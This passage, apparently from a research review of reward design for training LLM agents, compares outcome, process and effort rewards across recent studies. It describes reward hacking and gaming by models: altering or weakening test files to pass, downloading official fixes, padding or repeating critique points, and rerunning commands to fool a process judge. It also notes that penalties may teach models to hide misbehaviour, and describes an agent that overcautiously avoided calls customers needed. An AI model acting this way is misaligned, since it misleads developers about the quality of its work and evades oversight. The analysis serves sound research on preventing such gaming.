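Their second result is that the problem grows as agents get more tools, since every pair of tools can interact. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check, counting each tool and each pair, and 40 tools create 820. A developer who could run five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 24% with 40. These percentages count every interaction equally, though many pairs of tools may rarely be used together, and a test of the finished work can cover several interactions at once. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model different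 numbers of tools and measuring the unscored qualities, but they report no experiments of their own.

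## Adding process rewards to outcome rewards

The multitask theory predicts that an agent will neglect whatever its score leaves out. Recent experiments with outcome-only training have found this neglect, and several research groups have tried to reduce it by also scoring the agent's steps.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Judge models are a simple case. A judge model compares two answers to a question, writes a critique of both and chooses the better one, and developers use its verdicts to train other models. They usually train the judge itself with an outcome reward for choosing the same answer as a human, which it can earn half the time by guessing.

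*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares AI judges' critiques with those of human reviewers. In one example about the causes of the French Revolution, a judge correctly preferred answer A, but it cited A's structure and declared both answers factually correct. The human reviewer had preferred A because B contained errors. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a small model trained as a judge with outcome rewards. These percentages are approximate, because Gemini also decided which critiques were flawed, and it agreed with human labels only about 90% of the time. Flawed critiques behind correct verdicts were very rare on mathematics problems, since few wrong arguments reach the right number.

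Agents that take actions can also reach the right result in the wrong way. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small models on simulated system administration and customer service tasks. The tasks had rules, such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that the system had just refused. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to finish the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Li and Shi also cite an industry study in which coding agents usually produced working code but scored far lower on reliability and maintainability.

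These agents completed their tasks, so their failure is closer to cutting quality than to gaming the final check. Neither result shows how often agents tamper with the check itself, as the model in the earlier example did when it changed its test file.

### Four ways to combine the rewards

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources for a step's score: a fixed rule, a model trained on labelled examples, or a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. A rule can recognize a command that deletes a database, but a judge is needed to assess whether a search was useful.

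The developer then has to decide how to combine the step scores with the outcome. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and a judge rates how carefully it worked from 0 to 1. The table compares an honest fix, a cheat that alters the test file, and a careful attempt that fails.

| Reward rule | Honest fix, step score 0.8 | Altered test file, step score 0.2 | Careful failure, step score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
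| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Process reward with a fixed weight of 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Weight that decays from 0.5 to 0 | 1.4, later 1 | 1.1, later 1 | 0.4, later 0 |
| Process credit only after success | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Outcome, with a penalty of 0.5 for altering tests | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A fixed weight on the process reward keeps an honest fix scoring higher than a cheat, but an agent with little hope of fixing the bug can still earn some reward by appearing careful. If the weight decays, that incentive disappears, but so does the protection against cheating. Giving process credit only after success never rewards a failure, but the agent learns nothing when every attempt fails. A penalty works only if the developer has anticipated the misbehaviour and can detect it.

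The cheat earns a higher reward than the careful failure in every row. A model that never finds the honest fix would therefore still learn to cheat under all of these rules, unless the penalty were larger than the reward for passing.

### A video-editing agent that kept looking

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) compared outcome-only training with training that added process rewards at a fixed or decaying weight. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 716 trailer-editing tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

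Each task covered one stage of a human editor's work: choosing shots for part of a trailer, ordering chosen shots, trimming them, or adding sound and transitions to an edit whose pictures were already fixed. The agent had up to 100 turns to inspect the material and deliver a result, which was scored from 0 to 1. For choosing and ordering, the score measured agreement with the film's real trailer. An AI judge supplied part of the score for trimming and all of it for sound and transitions.

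A different AI judge supplied the process reward. It gave a turn 1 point for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that advanced the task, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error or proven repetition. The training program averaged three such judgments and compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other attempts at that task:

advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

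In the fixed run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 training updates. The decaying run branched off from the fixed run at update 20, so the two were identical up to that point. Its λ then fell to about 0.06 by update 25 and was zero from update 30.

| Training | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
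| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Decaying process weight | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before it delivered anything. It scored 0.482 on choosing shots, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and about the same as it would have scored by selecting every clip.

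The judge's rules could lead to this. Suppose that on turn 30, seven of eight attempts inspect another clip and learn something, which earns 1 point each. The eighth writes its final selection to a file, which the judge treats as routine and gives 0. Its process advantage is about −2.5, or −1.2 after multiplying by λ. If half of the attempts in the group succeed, a successful attempt gets an outcome advantage of only about 0.9. The sum is negative even if the eighth attempt succeeds, so training would make the agent less likely to deliver its result at that point. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest more generally that the agent came to overuse habits that had helped it earlier, such as looking at the footage and reconsidering its choices.

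The judge did little to discourage padding. It could deduct a point for repetition only if the agent ran exactly the same command three turns in a row, got the same result and had no need to repeat it, so an agent could avoid the deduction by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

Removing the process reward after update 30 restored the agent's incentive to finish, and this version had the best overall score. It scored 8% higher than the outcome-only agent but made almost twice as many tool calls. The next table shows where the extra work raised the score, with the average number of turns in brackets.

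| Task | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.821 (35) | 0.482 (70) | 0.804 (32) |
| Ordering shots | 0.500 (32) | about 0.46 (85) | 0.552 (53) |
| Trimming shots | 0.356 (38) | 0.276 (85) | 0.348 (54) |
| Sound and transitions | 0.201 (65) | 0.239 (85) | 0.293 (76) |

On sound and transitions, the decaying weight raised the score by 45% and the number of turns by 16%. On trimming, it raised the number of turns by 44% and the score was slightly lower, so some effort inflation remained despite the decay. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences in score could be due to chance. The increase in attempts cut off, from 0.3% to 44.1%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

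More detailed guidance did not help by itself. Another version trained the agent to imitate, word by word, a frozen copy of the model that was given suggestions for the next action. The agent's overall score fell to 0.044. When the copy was given the reference answers instead, the agent scored 0.277, about the same as with no training.

The study measured effort and task score. It found agents gaming the process reward but did not examine whether any agent got a good final score without doing good work.

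### Why the longest tasks gained most

An outcome reward gives every turn the same credit, which does little harm if most turns are good. For choosing shots, the process judge rated 55% of the untrained model's turns good and 9% bad. For sound and transitions, it rated 17% good and 36% bad, so an outcome reward for an above-average attempt would also reinforce many mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues measured this mixture as

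2 × (the smaller of good and bad turns) ÷ (good turns + bad turns)

which is 0 if all the rated turns are of one kind and 1 if good and bad are equally common. It came to 0.65 for sound and transitions and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other tasks. A process reward can encourage the good turns and discourage the bad ones within the same attempt, which would help most where the mixture is greatest.

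The turn limit may also be part of the explanation. The untrained agent already used 87 of its 100 turns on sound and transitions, compared with 15 to 22 on the other tasks. After training with the fixed weight, the agent used about 85 turns on most tasks, a large increase for ordering or trimming shots but none for sound and transitions. The fixed weight may have done less harm on this long task because the agent had little room left for padding.

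Sound and transitions was also the only task scored entirely by an AI judge, and both judges were Gemini models, so some of the gain could reflect their shared preferences. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the mix of good and bad turns while keeping the length and scoring the same.

### What a penalty adds

Li and Shi give a more general account of when a process reward can help, based on how much rewards differ between attempts at the same task. If the total reward is the outcome O plus λ times a process score P, the variance of the reward within a group of attempts is

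Var(R) = Var(O) + λ² Var(P) + 2λ Cov(O, P)

where the last term measures whether the outcome and the process score rise and fall together. When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, only λ² Var(P) is left, so the agent can learn only if the attempts differ in their process scores.

Rewards for progress often fail to meet this condition. In 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, none passed any of the hidden tests, so rewarding the share of tests passed would have given every attempt the same reward. Bad moves are easier to find because usually only some attempts contain them. Li and Shi therefore recommend penalizing bad moves and rewarding progress only where the agent already makes some.

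In theorem proving, a computer can check each step and count how many goals remain, so partial progress is easy to measure. A 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for each drop in that count took an average of 4.4 rounds of training to reach 90% success, compared with 7.0 for outcome-only training. In the runs that stayed stable, both versions ended at 100%, so the process reward shortened training without improving the final result.

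The last term of the formula matters when breaking a rule helps the agent succeed. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, each by breaking a rule and incurring a penalty of λ, while the four failures obey the rule. With λ = 0.5, the successes receive 0.5 and the failures 0, but once GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same as with no penalty. With λ = 1, the successes receive 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the failures, and the agent learns nothing. With λ = 2, the successes receive −1 and training favours failure. No value of λ can teach the agent to succeed within the rules, because no attempt in the group does so.

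Li and Shi apply each penalty only to the action that broke the rule. They also reward the compliant action and start training with a few demonstrations of it for the agent to imitate. Once compliance is reliable, they phase out the process rewards. On the simulated administration and customer service tasks, this method kept success high and made almost all attempts free of violations, with about as many actions as before.

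They then tried a harder test, TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands, and penalized destructive ones such as deleting a whole directory tree. Across five training runs, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With success this low, the experiment can't show whether obeying the rules would make a capable agent less successful.

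The agent also issued about 13 productive commands per attempt instead of 4. Li and Shi take this as evidence that the penalty had not made it passive. But the agent succeeded no more often, so the roughly nine extra commands also fit the definition of effort inflation.

The same doubt applies to their software repair experiment, where an 8-billion-parameter model solved essentially none of the bugs. The process reward encouraged running tests and making edits, and penalized untested edits and repeated failed commands. In two runs, productive actions reached 6.5 and 11.4 per attempt, compared with 1.5 under outcome-only training, but the agent still fixed nothing. Li and Shi describe this as better engineering discipline, and the penalized habits did become rarer. However, a developer would have paid for the computing behind several times as many actions without getting any more repaired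 programs.

Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, penalizing each step that the proof checker rejected and giving no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs because the model could avoid penalties by attempting nothing. A builder who was fined for every mistake and paid nothing for the bridge would likewise have no reason to start work. Adding credit for progress rescued one of the three runs. Results were most consistent when the model received credit for progress only in proofs that eventually succeeded, with no penalties.

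Badly chosen rules can have a similar effect. In a simulation of airline customer service, rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to avoid risky calls altogether, even when the customer needed them. Rules closer to the airline's actual policy prevented this, but they did not beat outcome-only training on average. These rules distinguished forbidden changes to a booking from permitted ones, but did not indicate which permitted change the customer wanted.

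Penalizing misbehaviour that the developer can see may also teach a model to hide it rather than stop. Li and Shi measured rule violations, the number of actions and task success, but not gaming of the final check.

### Making one reward depend on the other

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested more directly whether process rewards stop a model from reaching correct answers by invalid reasoning. They trained a tiny model, with 100 million parameters, on arithmetic word problems about things like animals in a zoo. A program generated each problem from a known chain of calculations, so it could check each of the model's steps as well as the answer.

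One reward that Zhang and colleagues tried gave the answer a weight of 0.2 and the steps a weight of 0.8. A model that guesses the right answer with half of its steps correct gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A solution with 90% of its steps correct, but a wrong answer because of a slip at the end, gets 0.72. An outcome reward would give the guess 1 and the other solution 0. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gave credit for the right answer only if every step was correct, so both of these attempts would get 0.

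The model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On harder problems, with 15 to 20, adding process checks raised the share it solved at the first attempt by 4% to 5%, counting a problem as solved only if the answer and every step were right. Structural errors in the reasoning became less common. This is evidence about one form of gaming the final check, but the test used the same kind of step check as the training reward, so training had directly rewarded what the test measured. The checker also had the correct steps in advance, which no developer has when an agent repairs unfamiliar software. The study did not measure effort.

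Wang and colleagues used the opposite gate for their judge models. A model received nothing for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict, and 1 + λ for a right verdict whose critique matched the main points of a human's. They didn't reward critiques behind wrong verdicts because those critiques were almost always flawed too, so a good score for one was probably a mistake.

They report an average accuracy of 0.648 with this gate, 0.628 when the process reward did not depend on the verdict, and 0.616 with no process reward. But the gated results on their seven benchmarks average only 0.634, so the gate probably added about half a percentage point over the ungated reward, which did better on two of the seven. The case for adding some process reward is stronger, since the gated version beat outcome-only training on all seven. It also gave right verdicts with flawed critiques considerably less often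 than similar-sized judges did, so it again reduced one form of gaming the final check.

### How models game the process reward

Wang and colleagues found that the process reward could be gamed as well. At first they scored a critique by how many of the human reviewer's points it covered, and the judge learned to write an excessive number of points to raise its coverage, much like a contractor's padding. They switched to a score that also penalizes irrelevant points, but after longer training the judge began to repeat identical points. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, and its responses became very long, though the paper gives no figures for their length. Wang and colleagues then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

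Software agents have found a similar trick. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a plan for each task and used fixed checks and an AI judge to decide whether each stage of the plan had met its goal. If a stage required repeatedly fixing and retesting a program, the agent could mislead the judge into accepting the stage by running the same test command several times.

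To address this, they used fixed rules that penalized habits such as repeating a command or running one that does nothing. The rules never added reward, so the agent could not gain reward from them. The table shows the reward for a single step.

| Attempt | Stage met its goal | Stage missed its goal | Stage met its goal, but the step broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
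| Failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 |

If no rule is broken, every step of a successful attempt earns more than any step of a failed one, so the agent can't make up for failure by completing stages. The rewards for completed stages still let it learn when all attempts fail. The training program used these rewards only when none of the attempts at a task succeeded or at least 75% did. Outcomes in those groups vary little or not at all, and Li and Shi's formula suggests that a process reward can add the most in such cases.

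To test the rules, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without them. Without the rules, the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than with them, and it repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training. It solved 49.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 56.0% with the rules. The untrained model solved 44.0%, so training still helped even though the agent was gaming the judge. With outcome rewards alone, the model improved for about 15 updates but was back near its starting level by update 20.

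*Lean4AgenticRL* therefore gives evidence on effort inflation, gaming of the process judge and task success, all from the same agent. It does not show whether the agent passed any hidden tests without properly fixing the program.

Rules have an advantage even over judges that make few mistakes. In another experiment by Li and Shi, a model judged its own actions, caught every violation and was right in 94% of the cases it flagged. When a fixed rule penalized the same violations, they fell to 0.38 per attempt and the agent succeeded in a third of its attempts. With penalties based on the model's own judgments, violations stayed at 0.94 per attempt and the agent never succeeded. Li and Shi attribute these failures to the 6% of flagged cases that were false alarms.

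The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is similarly cautious about models that score steps. These models are often better than outcome scores for choosing among finished solutions, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, because their scores are noisier and the model being trained may exploit the errors.

How the step scores combine also affects how easily an agent can game them. Li and Shi cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who argue for using the lowest score in a chain of reasoning instead of the sum. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, and the 0.2 is for a false deduction. The total is 2.8. If the model adds ten harmless restatements that score 0.9 each, the total rises to 11.8 and the average from 0.70 to 0.84. The lowest score stays at 0.2, and the model can raise it only by correcting the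 deduction.

However, scoring by the weakest step makes the process score very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge gives 2% of good steps a low score, a flawless attempt with 60 steps has about a 70% chance of containing at least one such error, which would determine its process score. Each extra step adds another chance of a low score, so the agent has a reason to skip useful checks as well as padding.

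## Charging agents for effort above a target

Under an outcome reward, an agent that passes the tests after 400 steps gets the same reward as one that passes after 40, and the developer pays for the extra steps. For agents that use tools, the bill can grow faster than the number of calls, because the model processes each call's output again on every later turn. A search that returns 2,000 tokens with 30 turns left adds about 60,000 input tokens.

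Agents make many unnecessary tool calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a judge model examine 221 attempts by two Qwen models at GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools. The judge found at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with another in 83% of the attempts, and it judged 68% of all calls removable in this way. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that redundant calls increase during ordinary GRPO training.

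The last term of the blended reward, an effort penalty, deducts reward for this work. Developers have to decide at what level of effort the penalty starts and whether an agent earns anything for staying below that level. They also have to decide whether the penalty applies to failed attempts, which matters most.

### A free allowance, then a charge

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters on about 1,500 synthetic software tasks. An attempt that passed the hidden tests after writing n tokens received a reward of

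1 if n ≤ N

1 − α ln(n ÷ N) if n > N

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. Failed attempts received 0, however long they were.

If, for example, the target N is 10,000 tokens and α is 0.2, a success that uses 20,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.86, while a success that uses 10,000 or 2,000 tokens earns 1. The agent shares the pain of an overrun but gets no gain from finishing below the target, so it has no reason to skip a useful check that fits within the target.

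Because of the logarithm, each doubling of length lowers the reward by another 0.14. The first 1,000 tokens above the allowance lower it by 0.019, while 1,000 more tokens at a length of 40,000 lower it by only 0.005. The agent's share of the overrun shrinks as the overrun grows, as the contractors' share did on the Channel Tunnel Rail Link. A success with 131,000 tokens, the largest context that Kim and colleagues allowed, would still receive a reward of 0.49 under the formula, which is more than a failure would receive.

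Training ran in five rounds, each with new tasks, and the penalty began in the third. The table shows the results on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified.

| Stage | Solved | Tokens written per attempt | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 |
| Round 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| Round 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| Round 3 (penalty begins) | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 |
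| Round 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 |
| Round 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 |

In the third round the agent solved more problems with 19% fewer tokens, but its answers then grew longer again. The tasks changed from round to round, and Kim and colleagues doubled the limit on turns in the fifth, so the table doesn't show how much of the change was due to the penalty. They also compared token growth during training with and without the penalty, and report that it limited length without noticeably lowering performance, but they give no accuracy figures for that comparison.

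The penalty counts only the tokens that the agent writes, not the command output it reads. After the penalty began, the number of steps nearly doubled, from 33.7 to 62.9. One likely reason is that the agent had largely stopped issuing several commands in the same turn. When Kim and colleagues retrained it to issue several per turn again, the average number of steps in their main evaluation fell from 53.5 to 36.6, and the solve rate fell from 61.5% to 59.6%. A developer who pays for turns as well as tokens would need to penalize both.

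*Bench2Robust* (2026) penalizes steps instead. A completed task's efficiency score starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 for each step above 12, to a minimum of 0.3. A task completed in 20 steps therefore scores 0.84. The score reaches its minimum at 47 steps, and further steps don't lower it, just as further overruns cost the members of an alliance nothing once they reach their cap on pain.

### A budget that shrinks with the answers

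Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, replaced the fixed allowance with a budget calculated from the model's own attempts. The model tries each mathematics problem ten times, and the budget b is the median length of the correct attempts. A correct attempt with n tokens earns

min(1, cos(πn ÷ 2b) + 0.8) if n < b

and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers always earn 0.

Suppose five of the ten attempts are correct, with lengths of 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, and the budget is 8,000. The two shortest correct attempts each get a reward of 1, and the other three get nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

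This resembles gain sharing, since only attempts below the target earn a reward, but the model gets hardly any extra reward for a larger saving. The cosine was meant to make the reward decline smoothly, but with the chosen constant of 0.8, the reward stays at 1 until an attempt has used 87% of the budget, falls to 0.8 just below the budget, and then drops to zero. On a hard problem where only one attempt in ten is correct, that attempt is its own median and earns no reward, so the model doesn't learn from it.

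The target tightens as the model improves. Training favours the shorter correct attempts, which lowers the next median, so roughly half of the correct attempts again exceed it. Average length in training fell from about 16,000 tokens to 4,000. For the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell only from 85.2% to 84.6% in the first 16 training steps, but it dropped sharply after step 20, so Zheng and colleagues stop training early.

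A contractor who expects the client to lower future targets in response to savings can save less now to keep the next target generous. GRPO gives a model almost no such incentive, because it compares each attempt only with others at the same problem and doesn't reward the model for keeping later targets loose. The danger in training is instead that the model keeps shortening its reasoning until it removes parts it needs.

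The method shortened answers with little or no loss of accuracy when it was stopped in time. The 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five benchmarks stayed at 82.8% while its answers became 46% shorter. A 122-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 88.2% to 88.1%, and its answers became 19% shorter.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a fixed budget of 12,000 tokens. It shortened answers by only 12%, with 82.1% accuracy, while a median budget with otherwise the same reward shortened them by 42%, with 81.2% accuracy. The fixed budget had little effect once most answers fitted within it. That is a drawback for a developer who wants the shortest possible answers, but it also means that the pressure to shorten them ends by itself. These models answered questions in a single turn, and Zheng and colleagues made only a preliminary investigation of agents.

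### Why wrong answers should not pay

The simplest design subtracts the penalty from every attempt:

reward = outcome − 0.3 × (tokens used ÷ maximum tokens)

Suppose a hard problem takes the maximum number of tokens to work through, and the model then has a 10% chance of getting it right. Working on it earns 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 on average, while an immediate wrong guess earns about 0, so giving up is better. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, working on the problem earns 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 on average and giving up still earns 0, so trying is better even when success is unlikely.

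GRPO makes the problem worse when every attempt at a question fails. Suppose the maximum is 10,000 tokens and four wrong answers use 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Their rewards are −0.03, −0.06, −0.12 and −0.24, and their advantages are about 1.0, 0.7, −0.1 and −1.6. Training therefore encourages the shortest wrong answer, however small the penalty is. If the penalty applies only to correct attempts, all four rewards are 0 and the group has no effect on the model.

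In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested these designs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They trained it on about 15,000 mathematics problems for up to 1,200 steps, with 16 attempts per problem, and varied only the reward. The table gives results on 500 test problems.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only (1,000 steps) | 88.8% | 4,091 |
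| Penalty on every attempt | 68.0% | 561 |
| Length affects correct answers only, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Length affects correct answers only, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive version of the correct-only reward | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The plain penalty cut the model's answers to about a tenth of their original length and its accuracy by a fifth. After 400 steps the results still looked promising, with 86.8% accuracy and 3,279 tokens, so a developer who ended the test there would have missed the later collapse. Rewarding correctness alone shortened answers by 26%, so effort doesn't always increase without a penalty.

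Lee and colleagues also report collapses with much smaller length terms on wrong answers. But the formula they print for those runs deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which is the reverse of the mechanism they describe, so the run with the plain penalty is better evidence for their explanation.

One of the two runs collapsed even though the length term applied only to correct answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this collapse to over-compression of the correct answers, which can happen when every attempt at a problem is correct and only length distinguishes them.

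Their adaptive version lowers its token budget as the average length of correct answers falls, as in *HMPO*, but it also adjusts the weight on brevity. It raises the weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has fallen by more than two percentage points. In the one run they report, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on the hardest of five difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

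*FrogNano* has a different safeguard. Before applying its penalty, the training program discards every group in which all attempts passed or all failed, so length alone never determines which attempts training encourages. Together with the free allowance, this should make a collapse less likely, although Kim and colleagues did not test the safeguard separately.

### Agents that pay for tool calls

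In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a correct answer lost 0.05 for each tool call, up to 16 calls, so a correct answer with seven calls earned 0.65. Wrong answers received −1 regardless of length. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 2.77 calls with this reward and 6.83 with an outcome reward alone, at about the same accuracy.

A flat charge ignores the fact that some questions need more calls than others. Ye and colleagues therefore gave each training question its own budget, which comes closest to the target in a target-cost contract. Before training, a judge model reduced a known successful attempt to its essential steps and listed the evidence that the agent needed to find. The number of steps became the budget, and it never changed. A correct answer earned

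1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

where u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the fraction of the evidence that the agent failed to find. Repeated calls counted twice. The constant γ sets the strength of the charge, and the tanh function keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5.

Suppose γ is 1 and the budget is four calls. An agent that finds all the evidence in four calls earns 1. With two calls it earns 1.23, and with eight it earns 0.62, so it shares both savings and overruns. An agent that guesses correctly without making any calls has missed all the evidence, so u is 1 and it earns 1, with no bonus for the calls it skipped. A failed attempt can earn partial credit for evidence, but it always earns less than a success.

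Ye and colleagues trained each model to work in two modes, which the user selects with a tag in the instructions. The low-effort mode penalizes each call more heavily. They compared their method with OTC-PO, an earlier method that measures calls against the shortest correct attempt in the group. The table gives success on 165 GAIA questions, with the average number of calls in brackets.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
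|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| 9 billion | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27 billion | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

Most of the trained versions succeeded more often and made fewer calls. But Ye and colleagues did not train a version on the outcome alone, so some of the gain in success may have come from the training itself rather than the charge for calls. Adding the low-effort tag to the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's instructions saved only about one call and lowered success to 37.0%.

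When the target moves, a model can almost stop making calls, as happened with OTC-PO. After step 300, the 27-billion-parameter model was making 0.01 calls per attempt in training, so the table uses an earlier version of it. The smaller models kept making calls. The fixed budget may not be the only reason *CARE-PO* stayed stable, because it also differs from OTC-PO in its charge for missing evidence and in adding a known successful attempt to each group. The baseline in *LightSearcher* (2025) is the fewest calls that have ever led to a correct answer, so it can only fall, and one lucky guess without a search would set it to zero.

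Many of the calls *CARE-PO* removed were wasteful. For the 9-billion-parameter model in low-effort mode, over half of the reduction came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those attempts had failed. But the judge classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary. The same model also became less accurate on four sets of simpler questions, most of which require combining two facts. On one set, 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

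In *ParaAgent* (2026), an agent saved effort in a similarly harmful way. When its developers removed the reward for respecting the order of dependent steps, the agent used only 3.52 turns per task, but its success fell by 5 to 6 points on two benchmarks, probably because it issued some calls before it had the information they required.

The timing of the charge may matter too. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* avoids a direct charge for a similar reason. It gives the model its own best attempts as examples. These use no tools if the model can answer without them, and otherwise are the attempts that succeed with the fewest calls. This reduced tool calls by 18% and raised accuracy by 1.85 points compared with standard training.

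### The cheapest way to pass

A penalty limited to passing attempts removes the reward for giving up, but it still favours a short cheat over a long honest repair, as in the earlier example of the altered test file. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempts to exploit the tests took 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task.

Suppose an honest repair takes 100,000 tokens and a cheat takes 20,000. If both pass, the *FrogNano* penalty, with the same assumed values as before, leaves the honest repair with 0.54 and the cheat with 0.86. As long as both exceed the free allowance, the gap depends only on the ratio of their lengths:

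α × ln(honest tokens ÷ cheating tokens)

For the range in *SWE-Marathon*, that gives the cheat an advantage of 0.16 to 0.60. To cancel it, a developer would have to detect cheating and deduct at least that much on average. If the developer caught half of all cheats, the deduction for each one caught would have to be twice as large.

None of the exploits in *SWE-Marathon* earned any reward, because the tests blocked them. It is a benchmark, so it shows how agents behave on long tasks but not how an effort penalty changes that behavior. No controlled experiment appears to have compared how often the same agent cheats when trained with and without such a penalty.

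*FrogNano* offers the nearest evidence. Kim and colleagues searched the agent's attempts for signs of cheating, such as weakened tests or downloads of the official fix, and had three language models judge the suspicious cases. About 2% to 3% of attempts involved cheating, with no clear rise over the rounds. The paper reports that the infrastructure blocked all of these attempts, although an appendix describes one, on the web framework Django, as confirmed effective. The most common cheat was to weaken a test, which the grading system then replaced with its own copy. Because blocked cheats earn no reward, the low rate doesn't show what the penalty would do if the tests were easier to fool.

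The share of attempts in which the agent ran some kind of verification rose from 53% before training to 94% after the last round. The hidden tests gave it a good reason to verify, and the free allowance may have left room to do so. But no version was trained without the penalty, so it's unclear whether the agent would have verified even more without it. In *CARE-PO*, the judge counted rechecking a confirmed result as waste, so a developer who copies that method should make sure the judge isn't removing useful precautions.

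A length penalty helps when a model games its reward by giving longer answers. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video. The scoring rule barely punished extra words, so the model listed many emotions, which made a match more likely. One penalty applied when the model gave too many words, and multiplied the score by the number of correct labels divided by the number of words given. With two correct labels and six words, the score fell to a third. All three penalties they tried stopped the long lists, and performance fell only from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1. The strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate during training, so a milder one was the better choice.

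### Experiments that combine all three rewards

Several developers now use outcome, process and effort rewards together. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of commercial models, describes a reward that sums a performance score, a process score and a bonus for finishing quickly. A researcher has to remove the parts one at a time to find out what each contributes.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-Orch*, came closest to doing this. They trained a model to divide a task among other models, and rewarded it for correct answers, for plans the others could carry out, and for low cost. Without the cost reward, the system used 24% to 82% more tokens and its performance fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points, so charging for effort seems to have made this system both cheaper and slightly more accurate. Without the reward for valid plans, the share of plans that worked fell from 95.4% to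 60.4%, but Liu and colleagues didn't report how this affected the final answers. They replaced the reward for correct answers with a simpler version but never tested the system without one.

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with five parts, one of which penalizes calls above a budget. The budget is 50% more than the number of calls a task requires, so a task that requires four calls has a budget of six. The budget matters because another part of the reward gives credit for each required step the agent completes, which encourages it to make extra calls in case one of them counts. Removing the penalty lowered scores on three benchmarks by about 9 points in total, and so did removing the reward for choosing the right tools. But the paper used credit for completed steps instead of a separate reward for the final result, so the experiment can't compare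 outcome rewards with process rewards.

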